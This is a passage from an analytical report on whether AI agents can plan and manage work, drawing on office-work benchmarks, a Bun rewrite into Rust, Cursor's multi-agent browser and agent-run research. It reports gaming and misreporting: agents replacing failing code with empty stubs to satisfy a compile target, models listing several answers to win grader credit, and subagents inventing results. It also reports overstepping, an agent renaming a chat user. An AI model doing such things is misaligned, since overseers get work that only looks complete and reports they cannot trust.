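| GPT-5 | 27.3 | 12.3 | 15.3 |

Consulting sounds closest to management, and five of the six commercial models did worst at it. But banking tasks have an advantage because they average 2.9 checklist items, compared with 4.7 for consulting. Law, with 4.6, is a fairer comparison, and every commercial model except GPT-5.2 did better at law than at consulting. Most of the consulting tasks, however, have little to do with deciding strategy. The 160 tasks include 35 analyses of scenarios and 31 of surveys or interviews, but only five require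 a strategic recommendation.

Scores on the original tasks rose quickly, and Mercor reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In July 2026 the company noticed that some models were listing several possible answers. These responses got credit because the grading only checked whether the right answer was included, even though a banker who sent a client three valuations to choose from would not have finished the job.

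*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised test that Mercor released in September. The test has 240 tasks, 80 for each profession, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. The judge gives no credit for an item on which the agent hedges, and the files now contain everything an agent needs to reach one answer. Fable 5.1 led at first with 68.6%. Mercor has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, with a margin of error of about four points.

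These scores can't be compared directly with the 24.0% at launch, because the revision clarified the tasks and made the marking stricter. Bennett and colleagues attribute the generally higher scores to the clearer specifications. Agents still differ in how often they look for missing information. Their instructions included a note that the workplace's messages might contain it, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, compared with 93% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sol and Kimi K3 both did much better on the same tasks when they searched. Agents are also still inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, the most reliable model when the revised test came out, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

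### Why one model gets three different scores

The table sets the three designs side by side.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, with expert grading on 220 | 240 | 480, later 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models | A short written answer |
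| Context | Supplied with the request | Supplied with the request | Spread among many files |
| Standard | As good as a professional's work | Acceptable to a reasonable client | Every checklist item met |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Newest best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 82.4% (revised tasks) |

Before APEX-Agents was revised, GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, 23% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The harness and reasoning settings differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

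Agents do not consistently do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.2 did far better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, which has the shortest tasks. Within GDPval, models win less often as tasks get longer, but in the Remote Labor Index, success stays flat or rises slightly with the hours a freelancer needed. Current agents struggle to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they may take only minutes to write a program that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore gave up on calculating a time horizon for this work.

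File types probably explain most of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The first agents succeeded mainly at editing audio, making images, writing reports and programming interactive charts, which they could do mostly through text or a media generator. The other two tests rarely require an agent to operate design software. Only 58 of the 480 original tasks in APEX-Agents required a file, but even there the three best models scored about five to seven points lower on those tasks than on the rest.

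The messages in APEX-Agents show that missing context makes a task harder. While writing the tasks, experts also tried them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revised them to be more difficult. This deliberately lowered the launch scores, and Brand and Burnham point out that it may have made the tasks less typical of real work.

The same work can receive different scores depending on the standard for accepting it. GPT-5.2 met 39% of the checklist items in APEX-Agents on average but completed only 23% of the tasks. In GDPval, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Other experts then rated deliverables that had lost, and about 29% of their ratings were in the categories for unusable work. If that share holds for all of GPT-5's losses, and everything that won was usable, then about 18% of its work was unusable. GPT-5 would then score 39% if its work had to match a professional's and roughly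 82% if it only had to be usable. A manager deciding whether to delegate a routine report may care more about the second figure, while a law firm would also want to know that about 3% of the losing work was bad enough to cause serious harm.

### Software and office work in one firm

GDPval results also vary by occupation. Some occupations had low win rates for every model, while the strongest models came close to professionals in government, retail and wholesale work. A task from a manager's job isn't necessarily open-ended. In one GDPval task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a report from two field investigators' accounts. The supervisor's harder decisions, such as which cases to accept and whom to send, come before the task begins.

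*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison by placing 175 tasks in one simulated software firm. The tasks include 69 in software, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and a few in other areas. The agent uses the firm's code repository, shared files, planning board and chat, where another language model plays its colleagues. Programs check most of the results, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

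The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Agents did better on software than on administration, finance and data science, where many models completed no tasks. Most people would find the office tasks easier, since programming takes more training. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on coding because well-known benchmarks measure it and public code is plentiful, while companies keep their administrative records private.

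The office tasks differed from the software tasks in tools as well as subject, so this result may not mean that software skill fails to carry over to other subjects. Many of the office tasks used office software in a web browser, which agents struggled with whatever the subject. One agent couldn't close a welcome message that covered the page. The categories are also small, so a single finance task changes the finance score by eight percentage points.

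Project management wasn't among the weakest categories, but its tasks are mostly clerical. In one, the agent moves unfinished work to the next planning period, tells the people responsible, runs a test-coverage program and writes a report. In another, it copies six figures from the planning board into a summary and posts it in the chat. In both, somebody else has already decided what the team should build and who should build it.

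Some failures do involve working with others. One agent asked a colleague whom it should meet next, and the colleague recommended someone by name, but the agent stopped without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat, so it renamed a different user to match. It treated a problem about people as a technical one, as did the start-up agent that sent invoices to get around an email limit.

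Xu and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, in a revision of their paper. The model is several generations old, so these results shouldn't be taken to show what agents can do now. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) later reused the simulated firm for a different test, in which agents have a large set of specialised tools. Running current models on the original tasks and reporting results for each department would show whether the gap between software and office work has closed.

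### The work that comes before the brief

The evidence of progress is strong on the first axis, from software to other subjects. In under a year, agents have gone from failing most banking and legal assignments to passing most of a clearer set, and their work on ordinary documents has matched or beaten that of professionals. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found broad, continuous improvement in over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks.

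Coding practice may not explain the rising scores, since developers can also train on office work directly. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises over 50,000 tasks that customers can license, in more than 30 fields. The company also published all 480 original APEX-Agents tasks with their answers, so later models may have been trained on some of them. This is less likely for the Remote Labor Index, which keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, but its scores have also risen.

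The tests provide much less evidence on the second axis, from specified to open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, team jobs such as project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. GDPval leaves out communication between people, and APEX-Agents tells the agent it can't ask for clarification. These exclusions make grading fairer, but they remove much of what a manager does, which is why METR warns against treating a job as a set of specified tasks.

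In one experiment, GDPval tested somewhat more open-ended requests by cutting them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context. This is consistent with the improvement in APEX-Agents scores after Mercor made its tasks clearer. In both cases, though, somebody had already chosen the assignment, and the agent only had to work out the details.

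In APEX-Agents, people did the more open-ended work before the agents started. The teams that created the simulated projects planned the work, decided what to deliver and revised it over several days. Mercor could test agents on this work too, by giving them only the client's situation and having experts compare their plans with the original team's. The experts could judge whether a plan was sensible, but the test wouldn't show whether the strategy made money.

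Agents also leave people with the job of judging what comes back. If a person reviews a model's attempt and redoes the work whenever it isn't good enough, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do it by hand

The average task takes 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 needed a few minutes per task, but with its 39% win rate, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. Even if the model always won, review time would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. A manager who wrote the request might review the work faster than an outside grader. Still, Brand and Burnham expect people to spend a growing share of their time planning, delegating and checking as agents take over these assignments.

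## Who does the planning in large software and research projects

Running a shop differs from writing a program both in subject and in how fully the task is specified. Large software and research projects allow a cleaner comparison, because agents know the subject well and the projects differ mainly in how much of the plan people supply. In each project, a person or an agent has to choose the goal, write the specification, divide the work, judge the results and decide when to stop.

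Three projects from 2026 split the planning between people and agents in different ways. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The software company Cursor used hundreds of agents, some as planners and others as workers, to try to build a web browser from scratch. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers.

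| Decision | Bun port | Cursor's browser | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Sumner | Cursor's engineers | The original authors, who set the question |
| Writing the specification | The old code and its tests, plus a guide by Sumner and Claude | Mostly the published standards for web pages | The agent, within the rules for a conference paper |
| Dividing the work | Sumner designed the steps, and agents filled in details | Planning agents | The agent |
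| Judging quality | Tests, reviewing agents and Sumner | Mostly the agents | AI reviewers, then the original authors |
| Deciding to stop | Sumner | An agent, after each cycle of work | The agent, up to a deadline |

The port is now in everyday use, the browser was a demonstration, and the original authors rejected both papers. The projects also used different models and differed in difficulty, so this contrast alone can't show how much the missing plan mattered.

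### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun had persistent memory bugs. Its old language, Zig, leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, causes leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner, who created Bun, considered C++ and a strict style guide before choosing Rust. He also decided to translate everything at once and to follow the old code almost line by line so that his team would still recognise it, and he described everything else as "tactics".

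The tactics still took planning, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Agents worked out how long the program needs each piece of stored data and recorded the answers for later agents. Other agents looked for faults in both documents, and Sumner checked the result himself.
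3. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
4. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which a workflow shared out among 64 agents.
5. Once the program ran, agents worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

In most steps, one agent made a change, at least two others tried to find faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. Sumner ran about 50 such workflows over 11 days in May 2026 and converted 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments.

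Sumner spent most of that time reading the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code kept disrupting each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which met the request but defeated its purpose. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. In this project, a person did the part of a manager's job that involves noticing when a stated target no longer matches the real goal.

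Agents did make some design decisions. When parts of the new program depended on each other in a circle, one workflow decided where the affected code should go and another moved it. But the agents could always find out what the program should do by reading the old code or running Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks and are written in a language that works with either version. Together, the old code and the tests amounted to an unusually complete specification, while a team designing a new product has no old code or existing tests to consult.

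The port's mistakes show what the specification didn't cover. Sumner counts 19 known cases where something that used to work broke, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value in the code that handles long file names. This cut the number of such names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded. The correct value was in the old code, but the new version had passed every test without it.

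Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 in model fees and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so neither his estimate nor the choice of this project as a success story is independent. It is easier to check that the port is in use. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun.

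### How much a human plan adds

Nobody reran the port without Sumner's plan, but Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison on smaller projects in *LongCLI-Bench*. They chose 20 programming tasks from more than 1,000 course assignments and real workflows, discarding those an agent found easy. The average task would take an expert over 16 hours. An agent passes if it meets every new requirement and breaks nothing that worked before.

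They then gave two agents different kinds of help. With a human plan, the agent gets the main steps, without code, before it starts. With self-correction, the agent sees which tests failed and tries again, for up to three rounds in all. With guidance, it can ask a person up to three times what to do next. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
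| None | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Self-correction | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| Human plan | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Human guidance | 45.0 | 58.3 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0 | 61.7 |

A plan roughly tripled the pass rate, which is strong evidence that these agents could write much of the code but approached it the wrong way. Feng and colleagues conclude that planning is a bottleneck. But self-correction using test results alone helped almost as much as a plan, with a difference of one or two attempts out of 60 if each condition had three runs. This contradicts their description of the gains from self-correction as marginal. The plan's clearer advantage was speed. Claude Opus 4.6 took 15 minutes per task with a plan and 44 with self-correction.

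In software, quick feedback can largely replace a good plan. An agent that starts in the wrong direction finds out from the tests and tries another. Managers rarely get such quick feedback or a second try. Planning skill may therefore matter more in management than in programming, although LongCLI-Bench doesn't test this.

The plans may also have been better than a manager could usually provide. Every task came with a solution written by a person, so whoever wrote the plans may already have known where the difficulties were. The plans covered only how to do the work, since a requirements document had already set the goal.

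*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that are given a different part of the plan. Each of its 115 tasks starts from an old version of an open-source program and lists the features that its developers added in the next release. The list includes details such as function names and default values, but the agent has to work out how to build everything. The typical release changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files.

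Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 13 models, completed 39.1% of the tasks within the two-hour limit. It finished an average of 69% of the work per task, with harder features counting for more. Agents often built several features, then failed at a later one or at fitting the pieces together. So even when they knew exactly what to build, agents still needed to plan, at least those using models from the first half of 2026. The best agents have since improved a great deal on large, clearly described projects, but there are no published results for them on either test.

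### Code that passes and code that a project would accept

Sumner used reviewing agents as well as tests because code can pass its tests and still be bad. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge into the projects. METR estimated that even the code that passed needed about 26 more minutes of human work, often because it lacked documentation or its own tests, or was hard to read.

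A larger METR study followed in March 2026. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This estimate accounts for the reviewers also rejecting roughly a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

The studies show that somebody had to apply a standard of quality that the tests didn't contain. When an agent stops because the tests pass, it leaves that work to whoever reads the code next. These results don't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise, but the agents got neither, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

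### Choosing between other people's proposals

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI published in February 2025, tested the same models on writing code and on a decision that managers make. It used freelance jobs that the software company Expensify had posted on Upwork. In the coding tasks, the model had to fix a bug or build a feature, and tests written by engineers checked the result. In the management tasks, the model read several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and had to pick the one the company's engineering manager had picked. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right in the public part of the benchmark.

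| Model | Writing the code | Choosing a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 37.0 |
| o1 | 16.5 | 41.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 44.9 |

At first sight the models were much better managers than programmers. But a typical management task offers four or five proposals, so blind guessing would be right about 22% of the time. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Then

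share it knows = (score − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22)

which gives 19% for GPT-4o, 25% for o1 and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the apparent advantage disappears, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost all of it does. These models are nearly two years old, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

SWE-Lancer's management tasks test choosing between proposals, which is only part of management. Setting a company's priorities also involves coming up with the options. By the time the model saw a task, somebody had noticed the problem, decided that it was worth paying to fix, and invited freelancers to suggest solutions. The model couldn't reject all the proposals, ask for a better one or spend the money on something else. It also never had to deal with the consequences of its choice. The answer key records what one manager preferred, which is a sensible standard for a technical question, but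 the preferred proposal may not have worked out best.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

A manager also has to divide work among others. Sumner did most of this for the Bun port by designing the workflows himself. In Cursor's first attempt to leave it to agents, all the agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing. They spent so much time waiting for each other that 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, since no agent was responsible for the whole project.

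Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planning agents studied the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each working agent focused only on completing its assigned task. At the end of every cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. In nearly a week, this system wrote more than a million lines of code for the browser.

That is impressive coordination, but lines of code are a poor measure of success, and Cursor didn't test how well one agent working alone would do with the same time and budget. The planning was also easier because public standards already describe in great detail what a browser must do, so much of it consisted of breaking an existing specification into pieces.

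Controlled evidence comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which Kim, Gu and colleagues published in December 2025. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on four benchmarks, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budgets the same. Whether a team helped depended on the work:

- On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent.
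- On planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.
- Teams tended to bring little benefit, or to do harm, once a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of the tasks.

A coordinator also helped limit errors. When agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, errors were about 17 times as common as with a single agent. With a coordinator, they were about four times as common.

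The Bun port was well suited to a team because agents could translate most of its 1,448 files separately, using a shared guide to keep them consistent. Running a shop is probably more like the Minecraft tasks, since prices, stock and cash all affect one another. Splitting that work among agents could worsen the results unless one agent keeps track of the whole shop.

Checking can work even when the checker is the same kind of model as the agent it checks. In the research runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. It had explicit instructions to double-check their work, and there was no comparison run without those instructions. It could also check claimed results directly against the files. The agent acting as chief executive of Anthropic's office shop instead had to judge whether a customer deserved a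 refund, and it was lenient in the same way as the shopkeeper agent.

### Research with only a question

The research project left the most planning to agents. Kirgis and colleagues worked with researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet published them, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

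Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model fees, money for computing and access to the web. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. The original authors reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' problems lay outside engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle without help, except for a fault in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the authors had started with.

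The agents started with the most ambitious of those ideas and gave up quickly when the first results were bad, so they ended with the least interesting one. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called a "huge leap". The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, so a failed test was weak evidence against an idea.

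Other AI models reviewed the agents' drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the narrow choice of data. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They never started again with better data, though they had the time and money to do so.

This contrasts with LongCLI-Bench, where feedback alone more than doubled the pass rate. A failing test identifies a problem, and the agent can tell when it has fixed it. A critical review mixes serious and trivial objections, so the agent has to work out which of them threatens the whole project. Both agents treated the objections as about equally important and gave too much weight to the one reviewing tool that gave their early drafts a favorable review.

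The agents also managed their resources badly. One run used only about a third of its budget for model fees and the other about 40%, and one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent instead spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one properly. Its paper had most of the same weaknesses, although the agent found a more realistic dataset.

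The study has some important limits:

- It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Having spent months on the same questions, they may also have preferred their own approach.
- Nobody gave a human researcher six days and the same question. The original papers took much longer, and conference reviewers hadn't yet accepted them.
- The agents had to hand in a paper. With no way to report that the project had failed, they may have written up negative results because they had nothing else to submit.
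- Some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They disclose this, and they have released the reviews and many of the records.

None of these explains why the agents left time and money unused, or why they didn't act on criticism they had asked for. Still, the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The group couldn't use Claude Fable 5 either, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

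Agents do much better when a research task comes with a specification. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. Members of the same group as Kirgis also used a similar harness to have an earlier Claude model build and publish an iPhone app.

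The original authors could help measure how much of the gap comes from planning. They could give an agent their question alone, then the question with a list of suitable datasets, then their full plan of experiments, and grade the resulting papers without knowing which was which. If the full plan led to a good paper, weak planning would be the main problem. If it didn't, the agents would also be failing at something the plan leaves out, such as interpreting results.

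### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research is now done by agents. These figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the agents.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" is one level on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, and it means that a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task. Only at the next level up does the AI find the problem and work out what needs doing, and Anthropic says that none of the work it measured has reached that level. People could therefore still be choosing every project, despite the large rise in the share that Claude "leads".

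The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic based it on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk. METR's (2026) outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, also gives some reason for caution. METR found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

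OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to expand or stop a project. By mid-August, agents at the company were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked, though this figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved.

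Another of OpenAI's findings bears more directly on planning. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. These successes were therefore often joint ones. The figure doesn't separate people who corrected a mistake from people who changed their minds about what they wanted, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

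OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. Token counts can understate the agents' role in planning, however, because a one-sentence instruction to switch projects might redirect a month of programming. Even a research director who made all the important decisions would produce little text compared with the team that carried them out.

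Both companies describe agents that do a growing share of the work within plans that people have made. This could still speed up research a great deal, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking how much research could accelerate before full automation. OpenAI's next target, which it wants to reach by March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher" that could also set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). The laboratories could track progress towards this by recording how many of their new projects agents proposed, and whether those projects turned out as well as the ones people proposed.

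## Whether the best coding models are also the best managers

Anyone choosing a model for management work can easily find out how well it programs, but not how well it manages. If the models that program best also tended to manage best, coding scores would be a useful substitute for a direct measure of management skill. That correlation wouldn't show that training in one skill improves the other.

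### What a rank correlation measures

To compare two tests, rank the models on each and find the difference d between each model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

It depends only on the order of the models, so it works even if one score is in dollars and the other in points.

Mixing old and new models can by itself produce a high rank correlation between two tests. Suppose that five models date from 2024 and five from 2026, and that every newer model beats every older one on both tests. Within each group of five, the two rankings are uncorrelated, so the squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 20. For all ten models they add up to 40, and the correlation is 1 − 240/990, or 0.76. The tests therefore seem to measure nearly the same thing, even though a 2026 model's rank among the 2026 models on one test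 does not predict its rank among them on the other.

Correlations between real benchmarks are about this high. Epoch AI found a median of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that the correlations depend heavily on the range of model release dates. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

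Comparing models released around the same time is a harder test of whether coding and management skills go together than comparing older models with newer ones. It is also more useful, because buyers usually choose among models released within a few months of each other.

### One general factor

If models that do well on one benchmark do well on most others, a single number should summarise a model's scores fairly accurately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second, uncorrelated sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

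The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, and the largest were on science questions, coding exercises and competition mathematics. Epoch AI interprets this component as general capability.

The second component was much smaller and only just distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were better at agent tasks than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. TheAgentCompany, the simulated firm with software and office tasks, had the largest weight. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness".

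The general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The two worlds would produce almost the same scores, but better programming would be a sign of untrained gains in management skill only in the deep one. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

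Many models in the analysis lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated the missing ones from similar cases, which probably makes the data look more uniform than it is. *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and points out that two studies from 2023 disagreed, one finding three factors in language models' scores and the other only one. Most of the benchmarks with large weights in the first component have fixed questions and known answers, so a general factor found among them may not extend to running a business.

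Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to calculate a separate index from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at mathematics as expected for a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software than their general index suggests. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general index. Anthropic may have invested more in mathematics, or skill at software may eventually have carried over to it.

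*The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes 22 benchmarks that Epoch AI added to its collection in June and July, including tests of agent work and forecasting. Epoch AI also lists Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending machine. Repeating the component analysis with these tests would be more informative, especially with several simulated businesses, since a single one can't show whether management tests form a separate group.

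There is a reasonable argument that coding and management scores should correlate. *PACE* (2026) proposes that cheaper tests can predict success on agent benchmarks because both depend on capabilities such as planning, recovering from errors and checking results. A manager needs these capabilities too. But coding benchmarks usually supply the goal, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the model would choose good goals.

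### Predicting which ventures would raise money

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared models' coding scores with their success at a task that managers and investors do. The study asked 19 models to predict which technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. It used 30 projects that were still collecting money and had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the results. The final amounts ranged from $10 to $481,926.

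Each model was given summaries of about 500 words that left out names and the amount raised so far. It compared every project with every other in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and a project's rank depended on how many it won. Csaszar and colleagues also recruited 346 people with management experience, who made three comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology.

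The table shows how well some of the predicted rankings matched the final one.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

This is good evidence that models can judge a business proposal at least as well as many people with relevant experience. The lead over the best investor is less certain, because with only 30 projects a gap that large could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The managers' combined ranking also isn't a fair test of crowd judgment. Their 1,038 judgments covered 870 comparisons, so most comparisons had only one judgment.

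The human ranking also depends on the scoring method. If each forecaster had picked five projects, the managers' choices would have included 85% of the money raised by the true top five, while the best investor's would have included 50%. The managers were bad at ordering the weaker projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which matters more to someone deciding where to invest.

### Coding scores and foresight

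Csaszar and colleagues then looked for benchmarks that predicted which models would forecast well. They used Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions that require several steps of reasoning; LiveCodeBench, which has competitive programming puzzles; and MMLU-Pro, which tests broad academic knowledge. The table shows how much a model's forecasting correlation changed, on average, when its benchmark score was one standard deviation higher, with standard errors in brackets.

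| Benchmark | On its own | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.084 (0.029) | +0.154 (0.052) |
| LiveCodeBench | +0.045 (0.034) | −0.051 (0.078) |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.029 (0.035) | −0.037 (0.062) |

Only Humanity's Last Exam was a statistically significant predictor. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that foresight benefits from connecting ideas across fields, and that following an algorithm's rules doesn't predict it. They call the analysis exploratory, but the second claim still goes beyond the evidence.

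The figures for LiveCodeBench are too uncertain to rule out a useful relationship. On its own, its effect could plausibly range from −0.03 to +0.12, which includes the estimate for Humanity's Last Exam. The two benchmarks are also hard to separate because their scores have a correlation of 0.84 across the 19 models (newly calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix). The models are not all independent cases either. Five are versions of GPT-5, three of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and most of these versions produced very similar rankings.

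LiveCodeBench is also a poor measure of what coding agents do, because solving a short puzzle is very different from working through a large project. The two Claude models in the study finished near the bottom at forecasting, although Claude models are usually better at software engineering than their general ability suggests. This is very weak evidence against the idea that strong coding models are good at judging ventures, since it comes from only two models by one developer.

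When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 new projects, the models' new ranking correlated at about 0.54 with the old one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did well, but many other models changed places. When repeated runs of a test agree only moderately, its correlation with any other test will usually be lower than the correlation between the underlying skills.

Even a precise result would cover only one part of management, because the forecasters didn't have to find the projects, invest in them or help them succeed. In the simulated companies, some agents correctly predicted that their money would run out and then did nothing about it. The models in the tournament also date from 2025 or earlier, and none is among the strongest today.

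### Eleven models in two simulated businesses

Simulated businesses cover more of a manager's job. If management is a single skill, models that do well in one simulation should tend to do well in another. Eleven models, all released within about a year of each other, ran both the software company in CEO-Bench and the football club in FM-Bench. Neither paper compares the two rankings, so the comparison below is this report's own calculation from the results published by Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. It ranks the eleven models only against each other.

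The CEO-Bench rank depends on the cash left at the end of a model's best run. Two models went bankrupt in every run, so their rank depends on how long their best run lasted. The FM-Bench rank depends on the average score.

| Model | CEO-Bench rank | FM-Bench rank | Difference | Squared |
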